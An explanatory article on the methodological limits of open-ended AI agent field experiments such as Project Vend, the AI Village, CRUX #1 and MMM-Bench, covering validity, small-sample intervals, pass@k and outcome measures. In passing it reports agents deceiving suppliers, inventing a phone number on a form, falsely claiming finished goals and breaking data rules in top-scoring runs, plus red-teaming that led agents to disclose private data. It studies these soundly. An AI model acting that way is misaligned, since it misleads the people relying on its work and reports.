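# Methodological limits of open-ended agent field experiments

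## What open-ended agent field experiments are

In an open-ended agent field experiment, researchers give an AI system a loosely specified goal, such as running a shop at a profit, and let it pursue that goal for days or months with real people, services or money. Such studies have multiplied since early 2025. AI companies, start-ups, universities and charities all run them, and most of the public knows them from news stories about AI shopkeepers and their mistakes. They also provide evidence about what AI systems can do and how they behave in unscripted situations, though the quality of that evidence depends heavily on how each study works.

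### The parts of a study

An agent is a model in a scaffold, acting towards a goal over many steps. The model is a trained language model in one exact version, such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. It takes in text, and often images, and puts out text, so it cannot click a button or pay an invoice by itself. The scaffold is the software around the model that makes such actions possible. It contains the prompts, the tools, the memory and the loop that lets the model act.

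In *How the AI Village works*, Binksmith describes the loop that runs each agent in the AI Village, a project of the research group AI Digest. The agents share a group chat, and each has its own computer. A server sends the model a prompt containing a description of its situation, the available tools, the agent's own notes and the latest events. The model replies with one action in a fixed format, such as typing text, clicking at given coordinates or posting a message. The server carries out the action, takes a screenshot and includes it in the next prompt. Because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, after every 40 actions the scaffold encourages the agent to write down whatever it chooses to keep, and a new session starts from those notes. Most of what the agent leaves out is lost. For example, Binksmith mentions agents that drop their Twitter account from their notes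 and never tweet again.

A run is one attempt by an agent, or by a group of interacting agents, from a given start to a stopping point. Its log is the time-ordered record of what the agent or agents received, produced and did.

The goal given to an agent can be very short. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent was told in its prompt that it owned a vending machine, should make profits by stocking popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent decided what to sell, at what price and when to reorder. An agent's counterparties are the people or other agents it transacts or talks with. Here, the customers were Anthropic's employees. Staff of Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and also played the wholesaler without the agent knowing.

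### How they differ from benchmarks

Researchers mostly measure AI with benchmarks, which are large fixed sets of tasks with automatic grading. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) places benchmarks and field studies on one gradient. The gradient runs from single questions and answers, through open-ended chat, agent tasks graded pass or fail, and agent tasks with added log analysis, to what the paper calls open-world evaluations. Open-world evaluations differ from the rest on five dimensions.

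| Dimension | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation | Project Vend, first phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | A sandbox, closed off from the outside world | Live users, services or platforms | Real customers and money, but a mock email system |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks of human work, in many interdependent steps | About a month of shopkeeping |
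| Number of tasks | A large suite | One task, or few enough to inspect closely | One shop |
| Human intervention | People only set up the environment | People may step in at obstacles incidental to the ability under test | Staff monitored the shop and did its physical work |
| Method of evaluation | One aggregate score over many runs | In-depth analysis of logs | A chart of the shop's net value and an account of episodes |

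None of the five alone determines whether a project qualifies. Kapoor and colleagues include a project in which agents at Anthropic wrote a C compiler (a program that turns C source code into code a machine can run). Although it took place in a sandbox, they count it because it was a single long task with human intervention and a qualitative assessment. They are unsure about Anthropic's use of agents to find security holes in the Firefox browser. That was real work in a real setting, but its purpose was to fix Firefox, and they treat such work as an evaluation only if somebody has systematically and publicly documented the agent's role.

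The term "open-ended field experiment" only partly overlaps with this category. The compiler project is not a field experiment, because it involved no real people, services or money. The AI Village is one, even in weeks when the agents choose their own goals and no particular capability is being tested.

### The recurring cases

Project Vend started in Anthropic's San Francisco office in spring 2025, when an agent nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop for about a month and lost money. A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), appeared that December and covers a phase with newer models, more tools, machines in New York and London, and a trial in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, still named vending as one of the businesses that agents run best when he spoke to an audience of executives.

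The AI Village has run every weekday since 1 April 2025. It began with four agents working two hours a day. Kozobarich, who followed it as an outside observer, reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that in 2026 it had 27 agents working eight hours a day, with goals that last one to three weeks and range from merchandise shops to reducing global poverty.

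CRUX #1 is the first in a series of experiments by Kapoor and colleagues. An agent built a simple breathing-exercise app for the iPhone and took it through Apple's review, with one avoidable human intervention. The app is live in the App Store. The group plans later experiments on AI research, AI governance, complex software engineering and physical tasks.

Project Deal was a one-week marketplace in December 2025 in which agents bought and sold personal belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the company ran four copies of the market in parallel, and in two of them it randomly assigned each person a stronger or a weaker model. The stronger model got better deals. Anthropic calls the study a pilot and has published it as complete.

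Andon Labs has since moved from vending machines to whole businesses. Its San Francisco shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026 on a three-year lease. SFist (2026) reported that the company told the agent, Luna, to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit. An Axios reporter found that Luna handles hiring, stock and prices, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). In August, Luna fired a worker for lateness after forgetting the policy it had written, according to Stan (*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, 2026). Schäfer reported in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that the shop was still losing money in September but that its staff were content.

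An agent called Mona was running Andon Labs' café in Stockholm by early May 2026. Willison (2026) relays in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. The company's website still lists both the shop and the café.

The newest case is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), in which agents think up their own businesses and compete for real profit. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that three models had five businesses each, with $1,000 per business, starting on 30 November 2026. All fifteen businesses lost money.

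### Three meanings of "experiment"

People call every one of these an experiment, and the word is doing at least three jobs.

Some open-ended agent field experiments are demonstrations, which test whether an agent can do a task at all. CRUX #1 is the clearest example. A successful demonstration supports an existence claim, a claim that something can happen, which is much weaker than a claim about how often it happens or why.

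The term often means an observed deployment, in which the organisers put an agent to work and record what happens. Examples include the AI Village, which Kozobarich compares to a field site, Andon Market, the café, and the seven office vending machines that Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes. An observed deployment can reveal behaviour that nobody was looking for, but it gives little help in explaining that behaviour because there is usually no second deployment that differs in only one respect.

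In the sciences, "experiment" more often means a controlled experiment, in which researchers assign different conditions, keep everything else as equal as they can and compare the results. Project Deal fits this definition because it randomly assigned models to participants in the mixed markets. MMM-Bench also assigned conditions by running three models under the same rules, though with only five businesses per model.

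A study's label is an unreliable guide to which kind of study it is. Anthropic describes Project Vend as a "free-form experiment", but also calls the same set-up a "demonstration" in a figure caption in its first report. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* repeats a description of the Stockholm café as a "controlled experiment", but one café run by one agent is an observed deployment, whatever controls the company has placed on the agent. A study can also be of two kinds at once. Project Deal demonstrated that agents can trade on people's behalf, and separately compared how well two models did it.

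### Validity, with a shop as the example

Validity is whether a study supports its conclusion, and there are several kinds. For example, the conclusion from the first phase of Project Vend was that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not yet able to run a small business.

Internal validity is whether a study supports its conclusion about its own setting. The shop lost money, but the model may not have been the reason. Anthropic thought many of the mistakes came from a lack of scaffolding, such as clearer prompts and easier business tools. If so, the same model might have broken even in the same office with better scaffolding, and the loss is weaker evidence about the model than it seems.

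External validity is whether the conclusion carries over to other settings. Claudius's customers worked at an AI company, and they immediately tried to make it misbehave. They also started a craze for tungsten cubes, which Claudius sold below cost. A shop selling snacks to commuters would face different pressures, quite possibly easier ones.

A study has construct validity if it measures the ability or tendency (the "construct") it is meant to measure. Anthropic wanted to learn about an AI's ability to manage and acquire economic resources, and tracked the shop's net value. But net value also depends on things that have little to do with management. For example, Claudius sold Coke Zero for $3.00 next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free. It deserves some blame for continuing after a customer pointed this out, but a competent human would not have made much from Coke Zero there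 either.

A tightly controlled simulation may have excellent internal validity but measure something unimportant. An experiment in a real shop may involve the right ability but leave no way to tell what caused the result.

### What the field gains and what it costs

Project Vend grew out of a simulation, so the two can be compared. In Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated shop, a model gets $500 and one simulated year to make as much money as it can. The simulation is easy to repeat, and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how the company ran three new models six times each in September 2026. Repeated runs allow the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* to give each average with a margin, such as about $15,500 ± $1,100 for GPT-6 Astra and about $11,200 ± $2,100 for Claude Opus 5. Andon Market has no such margin, because signing six three-year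 leases to get one would be impractical.

Open-ended field experiments are harder to repeat, compare and control than benchmarks. Research groups that use the same benchmark test agents on the same tasks, but two groups that each have an agent run a shop may get results that can't be compared. Customers and websites also change while the agent works, so researchers can't hold conditions constant. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that results can vary more between runs of one agent than between different agents, and conclude that open-world evaluations cannot cleanly rank models.

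In return, the agent faces real situations that nobody designed. During the second phase of Project Vend, an engineer asked Claudius to fix a price in advance for a large amount of onions. Claudius and the agent acting as its chief executive were ready to agree until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. The designer of a simulator would probably not have thought to include that. Simulations also produce surprises, as when all three models deceived their suppliers in the September tests, but only within the range of situations that the designers built.

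Kapoor and colleagues also argue that benchmarks can overstate ability, because any task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train on, and because test questions leak into training data. Benchmarks can also understate ability when a capable agent gets stuck on a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out, or runs through a small budget. With one long task, people can clear such obstacles for the agent and spend what the task needs.

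Open-ended agent field experiments can provide early warning. The agent in CRUX #1 built and submitted its app in about 45 minutes, for $25 in model usage. Almost all of the remaining cost of roughly $1,000 went on checking whether Apple had replied. If one agent can do this now, thousands of automated submissions may follow, and the group told Apple four weeks before publishing. The warning is useful even without a success rate. However, Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objection, so the run does not show how the agent would have dealt with a rejection.

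The same run shows what a score can miss. Apple approved the app, so a benchmark that recorded only whether it got published would have counted the run as a success. But according to the log, the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form. The finished app also has a sound switch that does nothing.

Kapoor and colleagues point out that large samples are necessary only for measuring average performance, and that a few well-supported attempts can show the best an agent can do. This argument for small samples works for CRUX #1 but is much weaker for Andon Market or the AI Village, where people mostly want to know how agents ordinarily behave when left to themselves, and ordinary behaviour is a kind of average.

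## What a single run can and cannot show

Most open-ended field experiments consist of a single run, which supports some of the conclusions readers draw from it far better than others. The table below uses the example of CRUX #1, in which Kapoor and colleagues had an agent publish an iPhone app.

| Claim | In the case of CRUX #1 | What the single run contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can do X | It can get a simple app approved | Enough, if the log shows that the agent did the work |
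| The agent usually does X | It gets most such apps approved | Very little, because the success rate could be almost anything |
| The agent does X more than another agent | It gets more apps approved than an agent built on another model | Nothing, because no other agent tried |
| The agent does X because of Y | It succeeded because of its model rather than its scaffold | A hint from the log at best, because nobody changed one and kept the other |

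One success shows that an agent can do something, but one failure does not show that it can't. Claudius lost money in its first month, but even an agent that makes money in most months will sometimes lose money. A single failure does show that the agent doesn't always succeed.

An existence claim also covers only the conditions of the run. Getting one very simple app through an easy review does not show that an agent can develop apps in general.

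In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky calls the Village's events "existence proofs" and warns that other runs might have turned out entirely differently. But Tekofsky also reports that Claude Opus 4.5 worked at nearly twice the pace of Claude Sonnet 3.7, with 15 chess matches to 8 and 18 museum exhibits to 8. The gap is wide and goes the same way in both goals, so Opus 4.5 probably was faster. It is harder to attribute the gap to the model, because there was only one instance of each and Sonnet 3.7 had been accumulating notes for months longer.

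### Intervals for very small samples

One success reveals little about a success rate, and researchers can calculate how little. Suppose that they have settled what counts as success (often the harder problem), that every run has the same unknown chance p of succeeding, and that no run affects another. A 95% confidence interval is a range of values for p, calculated by a method that captures the true value in at least 95% of studies. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval excludes a low value of p if it would give less than a 2.5% chance of at least as many successes as the researchers saw. It excludes a high value if it would give less than a 2.5% chance of that many successes or fewer.

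If an agent succeeds with probability p, the chance of one success in one run is p. The lower limit of the 95% interval is the value of p that makes this chance 0.025, and a success can't rule out any higher value, so the interval runs from 0.025 to 1. The chance of five successes in five runs is p^5, which equals 0.025 when p is about 0.48, so the interval runs from about 0.48 to 1. An agent that fails half the time would still succeed in all five runs in one five-run study out of 32, on average.

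Safety researchers often find that something bad has not happened in any of n runs. If the runs are independent and each has probability p of producing the bad outcome, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The bound is one-sided, with the whole 5% error allowance assigned to rates above it, because the question is only how high the rate could be. For large n it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

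| Runs without the event | Exact upper bound on its rate | Approximation 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | (useless) |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |

The same formula works for good events that never happened. None of the fifteen businesses in MMM-Bench made a profit. If they were independent attempts, the upper bound on the share of such businesses that would make a profit is about 18%. Each model had only five businesses, so the bound for any one model is 45%.

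These intervals use only the count from the study. Someone who has watched the same model build dozens of working apps can reasonably believe that CRUX #1's chance of success was much higher than 2.5%, but most of the evidence for that belief comes from the other apps.

### Best case and reliability

Two standard measures separate what an agent can do at its best from what it does reliably. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For a single task with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. An agent that succeeds half the time therefore has a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 3%.

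In practice nobody knows p. Researchers make m attempts, count c successes, and consider every possible selection of k attempts from the m. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the estimates are:

- pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

For example, three successes in ten attempts give a pass@2 of 53% and a pass^2 of 7%. A benchmark then averages these figures over its tasks.

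*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports both measures for coding agents that attempted the same 500 tasks ten times. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass@5 would have been about 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. The actual figures are much closer together because the agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

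Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, is the right measure for best-case claims. It suits an early warning like CRUX #1 because a spammer can submit a hundred apps and lose little on the ones Apple rejects. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting pass@k, for k well above 1, alongside any best-case result. For reliability claims, the right measure is pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed. It suits a shopkeeper better because an owner who opens five shops bears the losses of all five.

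With only one run, k is 1 and the two measures are the same. Unpublished attempts also count toward k, so a team that tries four times and writes up its one success is presenting a pass@4 result as pass@1.

### Why a long run is not a large sample

Andon Market has been open for hundreds of days, which is plenty for estimating this shop's average takings. Those days are far less useful for predicting how another shop run by the same agent would do, because they all share a location, a memory and a set of early decisions.

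The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would pin down an average as precisely as the correlated observations do. If every pair of days has the same correlation ρ, then n days have an effective sample size of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If n days are independent and each has variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n. A correlation of ρ between days multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, because the days tend to be good or bad together and their errors cancel less.

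For 100 days with a correlation of ρ = 0.3, the effective sample size is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.3) = 100 / 30.7, or about 3 independent observations. It can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 3.3 here, so 1,000 days would also give about 3.

The result depends on any two days being equally correlated, however far apart they are. Some influences do persist like that, such as the shop's location or a mistaken note that the agent never corrects. Others fade, such as a late delivery. If the correlation were 0.3 between neighbouring days and 0.09 between days two apart, falling by the same factor with each further day, the same 100 days would be equivalent to about 54 independent ones.

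A single run cannot measure a lasting influence. If something raises or lowers takings equally every day, it looks like part of the shop's average, and only other runs can reveal it.

### Path dependence

A process is path-dependent if early chance events affect where it ends up. Agents are prone to this because each thing a model writes becomes part of what it reads next. Bjarnason and colleagues compared repeated runs of the same coding tasks token by token (a token is a word or part of one) and found that runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and that these small differences grew into different strategies. Setting the temperature to 0, which makes the model always pick the most likely next token, did not remove the variation in scores, because tiny numerical differences on the servers can still change which token is picked when two are almost equally likely.

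Persistent memory can prolong the effects of a chance error for weeks. During the AI Village's contest to run merchandise shops, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product because it kept misclicking. It recorded these misclicks in its memory as interface errors, which led it to attribute the next one to a system bug as well. It also published a plea for help as a "trapped AI".

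Tekofsky gives this as an example of a general limitation of the Village, which has one instance of each model, with one memory. Nobody knows whether a fresh copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro would have developed the same pattern. Tekofsky still writes in the summary that Gemini agents "catastrophize", a generalisation that rests largely on one instance of one model. Gemini 3 Pro, a later model from the same company, persisted through setbacks without expressing distress.

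Having several agents in the Village provides less evidence than their number suggests, because they talk to each other. When OpenAI's o3 hallucinated a list of 93 contacts, every other agent came to believe the list existed, and they lost more than eight hours as a result. Counting each agent's belief as a separate error would be misleading, since they all came from o3's mistake.

One way to test for path dependence is to copy a run partway through and remove the agent's experience from one copy. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Final Scores* with seven models on long research and engineering tasks. Near the middle of a run, they let one copy continue normally. In the other, they restarted the agent with the same half-finished solution but erased its conversation history, notes and code comments. They then compared the next version each copy submitted.

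Across 32 tasks, keeping the experience raised the average scores of six of the seven models by 0.036 to 0.145 on a scale from 0 to 1, and lowered the seventh's by 0.013. In a minority of cases the experience did harm, because the agent held on to a misleading conclusion or kept refining a poor approach. A similar test in the Village would have given a fresh Gemini 2.5 Pro the same computer and half-built shop.

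### How much identical runs differ

Several research groups have repeated identical runs often enough to measure how much the results vary. They mostly used coding tasks or simulations, where the environment hardly changes. Real customers and websites add more variation, so their figures are more likely to be too low than too high for a real shop.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) repeated a single task more than any other study here. It gave agents a program that predicts which US flights will leave late and asked them to improve it. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The study ran each of six pairings of an agent program with a model 52 times. Among runs that followed the task's data rules, the standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107 for the median pairing, which is larger than the 0.0095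 gap between the average scores of the best and worst pairings. When the study compared two pairings that used the same model, with three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time. With one run of each, that share would be even closer to 50%.

One run would have been enough to answer the cruder question of whether these agents usually improve the starting program. All 302 runs that kept to the rules improved it, so any one of them would have correctly suggested that they usually do. But without the other 301 runs, nobody could have known that one was enough.

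In ten of the 312 runs in that study, the agents broke the data rules, for example by training on data that they were only supposed to use for evaluation. Those ten runs included the seven with the highest scores. A team that picks its best run to show what an agent can do may therefore pick one in which the agent broke the rules instead of doing the task as intended.

The same agents can also rank differently by average score than by best score. In their main comparison, Li and colleagues ran seven models three times on each of 36 tasks, for 756 runs, with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. The strongest and weakest models were 0.237 apart on average score but only 0.122 apart on the best of three runs. So the weaker models could often find a competitive solution, but less consistently. On the four tasks about programming graphics chips, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score and GPT-5.5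 had the highest best-of-three score.

The repeated runs most relevant to Project Vend come from its simulated predecessor, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which ran each model five times in its original version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average net worth of $2,218, but its worst run ended at $476, below the $500 it started with. The average for o3-mini was only $907, but it made money in four of its five runs, compared with three for Sonnet. Which model did better depends on how much the owner wants to avoid a loss.

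The logs differ as much as the balances, even though the model, scaffold and starting conditions were the same. In its most profitable run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked its stock and identified that sales rose at weekends. In its shortest run, it treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, failed to restock, tried to close the business, and attempted to contact the FBI when it was still charged the daily fee. Reports on each run alone would have given readers opposite impressions of the model.

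The human comparison in Vending-Bench was a single run by one person, who finished with $844. Backlund and Petersson think human results would vary much less than the models' did. That's plausible, but a single run can't show how much human results vary.

Even five runs per model are too few to rank models with similar scores. On the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard of September 2026, Andon Labs listed Claude Opus 4.7 at $10,937 ± $1,181, about $250 behind Claude Opus 5. That gap is much smaller than the ± figure, so the order of the two models means very little. GPT-6 Astra's lead of about $4,300 over Opus 5 is stronger evidence of a real difference, but how strong depends on what the ± figures represent. If they are standard deviations between runs, the lead is about four times its standard error, and if they are standard errors, it is less than twice.

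Benchmarks with many tasks often look steadier than single tasks because ups and downs on different tasks cancel out. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of one coding agent whose overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points out of 100. But of the 32 test cases behind that score, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 in only some runs. An open-ended field experiment usually has one task, so a single run is like one attempt at one of those 32 cases.

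Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this kind of instability for 15 models, using 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks with five runs of each. They scored each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, then averaged the scores over tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four of the five runs, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three.

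Consistency across repeated runs was low for all the models. It improved little over two years of releases, although accuracy rose considerably, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The study covers two benchmarks with one scaffold each, so agents might be more consistent with other scaffolds. The measure is still useful because a single run per task cannot show whether an agent with 60% accuracy solves the same 60% of tasks every time or has a 60% chance of solving each one.

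A model's score on a single task can vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. A different model scored 0.10 in all three of its runs, and *SaaS-Bench* suggests that this was a fixed weakness rather than chance. That may be right, but three runs are weak evidence, because the exact 95% confidence interval for how often the model scores that low is 0.29 to 1.

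### When one counterexample is enough

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues openly argue in *Agents of Chaos* that one case is enough in safety research. For two weeks in February 2026, they ran six agents on isolated virtual machines with persistent memory, email, a chat server and command-line access. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers took part and were encouraged to make the agents fail. The study describes eleven cases of failure and some unsuccessful attempts to cause failure.

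Shapira and colleagues argue that one concrete counterexample is enough to show that a system is vulnerable, whereas showing that it is robust requires extensive evidence. They say they did not aim to estimate failure rates.

A single disclosure is enough to refute the claim that an agent never gives its owner's private data to strangers. One failure also matters in practice, because attackers can keep trying. The relevant measure for an attacker is pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts, and k can be large. If an attack works 2% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

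In one test, an agent refused more than 14 variations of a malicious request. Even if these were 14 independent trials, the upper bound on the request's success rate would be about 19%. Variations that one researcher tries on one agent are unlikely to be independent, so the evidence of robustness is weaker than that.

A counterexample applies only to the system that produced it. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework whose security advice is to keep untrusted people away from an agent's communication channels. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not follow this advice, and they also gave the agents broader permissions than the default. The failures show that this set-up was vulnerable, but it would take further evidence to show that a set-up that follows the advice is vulnerable too.

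Showing that a failure can happen does not show how often it happens. In their discussion, Shapira and colleagues write that agents "frequently report having accomplished goals that they have not actually achieved". Supporting "frequently" would require a count of how many times the agents reported finishing something and how many of those reports were false, which the study does not give. The researchers also did not document all of their unsuccessful attempts, so the eleven cases could have come from 20 attempts or 2,000. Even a complete count would only give the failure rate when experts are trying to cause failures, which is probably much higher than the rate in ordinary use.

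The study's eleven cases illustrate different ways of failing. The study calls them "representative", but without a record of everything that happened, nobody can tell whether they are typical.

The cases also can't show which model is safer, because the Kimi and Claude agents had different owners and ran on different chat servers. Even agents on the same model could respond differently. When one researcher separately asked both Claude Opus 4.6 agents to move a file, one refused and the other complied. If she had asked only one, her conclusion about the model would have depended on which agent she asked.

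## Measuring success when the goal is open-ended

Measuring a success rate requires defining success. For a goal like running a business, there are many reasonable definitions, and the choice can change which model scores best.

### From a goal to a number

The construct is the ability that a study is designed to measure, such as skill at running a business. An outcome measure is the quantity recorded to represent success or failure, such as the money in the bank on the last day. Nearly all outcome measures in field experiments are proxies, which means they track the construct only indirectly and either can change without the other. For example, a shop's bank balance can rise because its agent negotiates well or because the office next door hires fifty people.

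Researchers have to decide which costs to include, how to value unsold goods and when to stop counting before they can turn "run a profitable business" into a number. In the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic told the agent that Andon Labs would charge it by the hour for physical work, so labour reduced its profit. Andon Labs scores the simulated shop in Vending-Bench 2 by its bank balance after one year. Unsold stock doesn't count, so an agent that refills its machine on the last day scores worse than one that lets it run empty.

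The same run can look very different depending on how success is measured. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent that had 24 hours to grow an existing iPhone app "as much as possible". The headline loss was $447, but the agent's cash fell only from $350 to $250.50, so the headline figure must include something else, presumably the cost of running the model. The app brought in no new revenue, but it went from 61 users to 66, which is 8% growth if growth is measured in users.

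When the goal is "raise money for charity," success can be counted in dollars, but the total donated includes money some donors would have given anyway and leaves out what the agents cost. Kapoor and colleagues put the running cost of the AI Village at about $50,000 a year, or nearly $1,000 a week. If its agents spent two weeks raising $1,500, they would have cost more than they raised. The total would still be a reasonable measure of whether agents can persuade people to give, but a poor measure of whether they are a good way to fund a charity.

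### Fifteen businesses without a profit

In MMM-Bench, three models each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece and had 77 hours to make as much profit as they could. Andon Labs lists the sales and loss of every business, and Faisal gives the revenue. Spending in the table below is revenue plus loss.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss per business | $203 | $89 | $256 |
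| Median loss | $134 | $64 | $273 |
| Smallest and largest loss | $95, $503 | $18, $254 | $130, $311 |
| Sales | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Businesses with a sale | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Revenue | $698 | $0 | $128 |
| Revenue per dollar spent | $0.41 | $0 | $0.09 |

The official ranking uses average profit, so Astra came first without selling anything. On every measure of selling it came last.

Astra's lead over Claude is also fairly weak evidence. The lead is $113 per business, but results varied so much among each model's businesses that this is only about 1.3 standard errors, assuming the businesses are independent. A repeat could easily reverse the order. Neon's average loss was about three standard errors worse than Astra's, so that difference is more likely to be real.

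An agent that did nothing would have kept its $1,000 and beaten all fifteen businesses. Astra came close to doing nothing. According to Faisal, it spent only $65 per business on advertising and read a rule about 24-hour delivery so literally that it turned away paying customers. Andon Labs said Astra won because it had calculated that doing nothing was most profitable. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company thought this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data.

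In Astra's defence, knowing when not to spend is part of running a business, and Claude got back only 41 cents for each dollar it spent. But an agent with good judgement and an agent that avoids all effort would both end up near zero here, so their profits wouldn't show which was which. Profit could distinguish them only in a market where a well-run business makes money within the time allowed.

Most businesses can't be judged by their profit after only 77 hours. Suppose a business costs S dollars to set up and then earns a surplus of m dollars a day. After T days its profit is mT − S, which stays negative until day S/m. With S = $200 and m = $5, the business is $184 down after 77 hours, breaks even on day 40 and is $250 ahead after 90 days. Before day 40, an agent that did nothing would score higher on profit. So profit after 77 hours mostly measures how little an agent spends at the start.

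Claude's funeral-programme business shows the problem. It had the highest revenue of the fifteen ($338 from two sales) and the largest loss ($503). Three days is too short to tell whether the $841 it spent was a waste or an investment. Extrapolating from those days wouldn't help either, because the benchmark began on 30 November and one of Claude's other businesses, Santa Picked Up, probably has little future after Christmas.

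A short measurement period can also make an agent look more successful than it is. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) appeared about two weeks after the agent Mona took over the café in Stockholm. A much-publicised café attracts curious visitors in its first two weeks, and some of the bills for that period arrive later.

The MMM-Bench losses also leave out the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish. This could be the largest cost. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents spent about $360 on real purchases over 72 hours and about $2,800 on model usage. If the proportions in MMM-Bench were similar, including model usage could change the ranking as well as the size of the losses.

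Fifteen losses in 77 hours are also only weak evidence that these models can't run a profitable business, because a human founder starting from nothing would probably have a loss after three days too.

### An approved app and a $1,000 bill

Kapoor and colleagues made clear that CRUX #1 was meant to test whether an agent could get through Apple's submission process, not its software engineering. Their main outcome measure was whether the app got published.

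Given what the experiment was testing, the app's useless sound switch hardly matters. The visible formatting errors in the screenshots the agent uploaded and the invented phone number on the form matter more, because preparing screenshots and filling in forms were part of the process under test. Apple approved the app despite these defects, so its approval is poor evidence that the agent did each step properly, though it is still good evidence that an agent can get an app published.

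The cost record depends just as much on the question. Of the roughly $1,000 spent, only $25 went on the app and most of the rest went on checking for Apple's reply. The researchers had set the agent to check every 5 minutes instead of the scaffold's usual 30, so the total mostly reflects that setting and the ten days Apple took. Partway through, the agent, unprompted, handed the checks to subagents and shortened its memory files, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. At $35 an hour, ten days of waiting would have cost $8,400.

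Setting everything up took another eight hours of staff time and $50. A developer who wants a single app should count all of this in the cost. A spammer who wants a thousand apps only has to do the set-up once and can use cheap checks, so the $25 is much closer to the relevant cost.

### The compiler and the browser

Two large software projects from early 2026 drew both admiration and mockery, largely because people had different constructs in mind.

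Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes the project as a stress test of what models can just barely achieve. Sixteen agents wrote 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, for just under $20,000. Their compiler passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites and could build a working Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. This was impressive evidence of how quickly agents were improving.

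Claude's compiler did badly as a practical tool. harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026) compared it with GCC, the long-established open-source compiler. Claude's compiler compiled all 2,844 C files of the Linux kernel without an error, but the last step, linking them into one program, failed with about 40,000 errors. Carlini had warned that the compiler's own linker was still somewhat buggy. The compiler built the database program SQLite correctly, but the resulting program took over two hours to finish a benchmark that GCC's version finished in about ten seconds. Within hours of the release, a user also reported that the example in the project's instructions, a program that prints "Hello world", did not compile.

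The blog's headline figure for SQLite is a 737-fold slowdown. One of the benchmark's 42 operations accounts for about 98% of the two-hour runtime, and without it the slowdown would have been roughly tenfold. Both figures are correct, but the tenfold one is more useful to someone who never runs that kind of operation.

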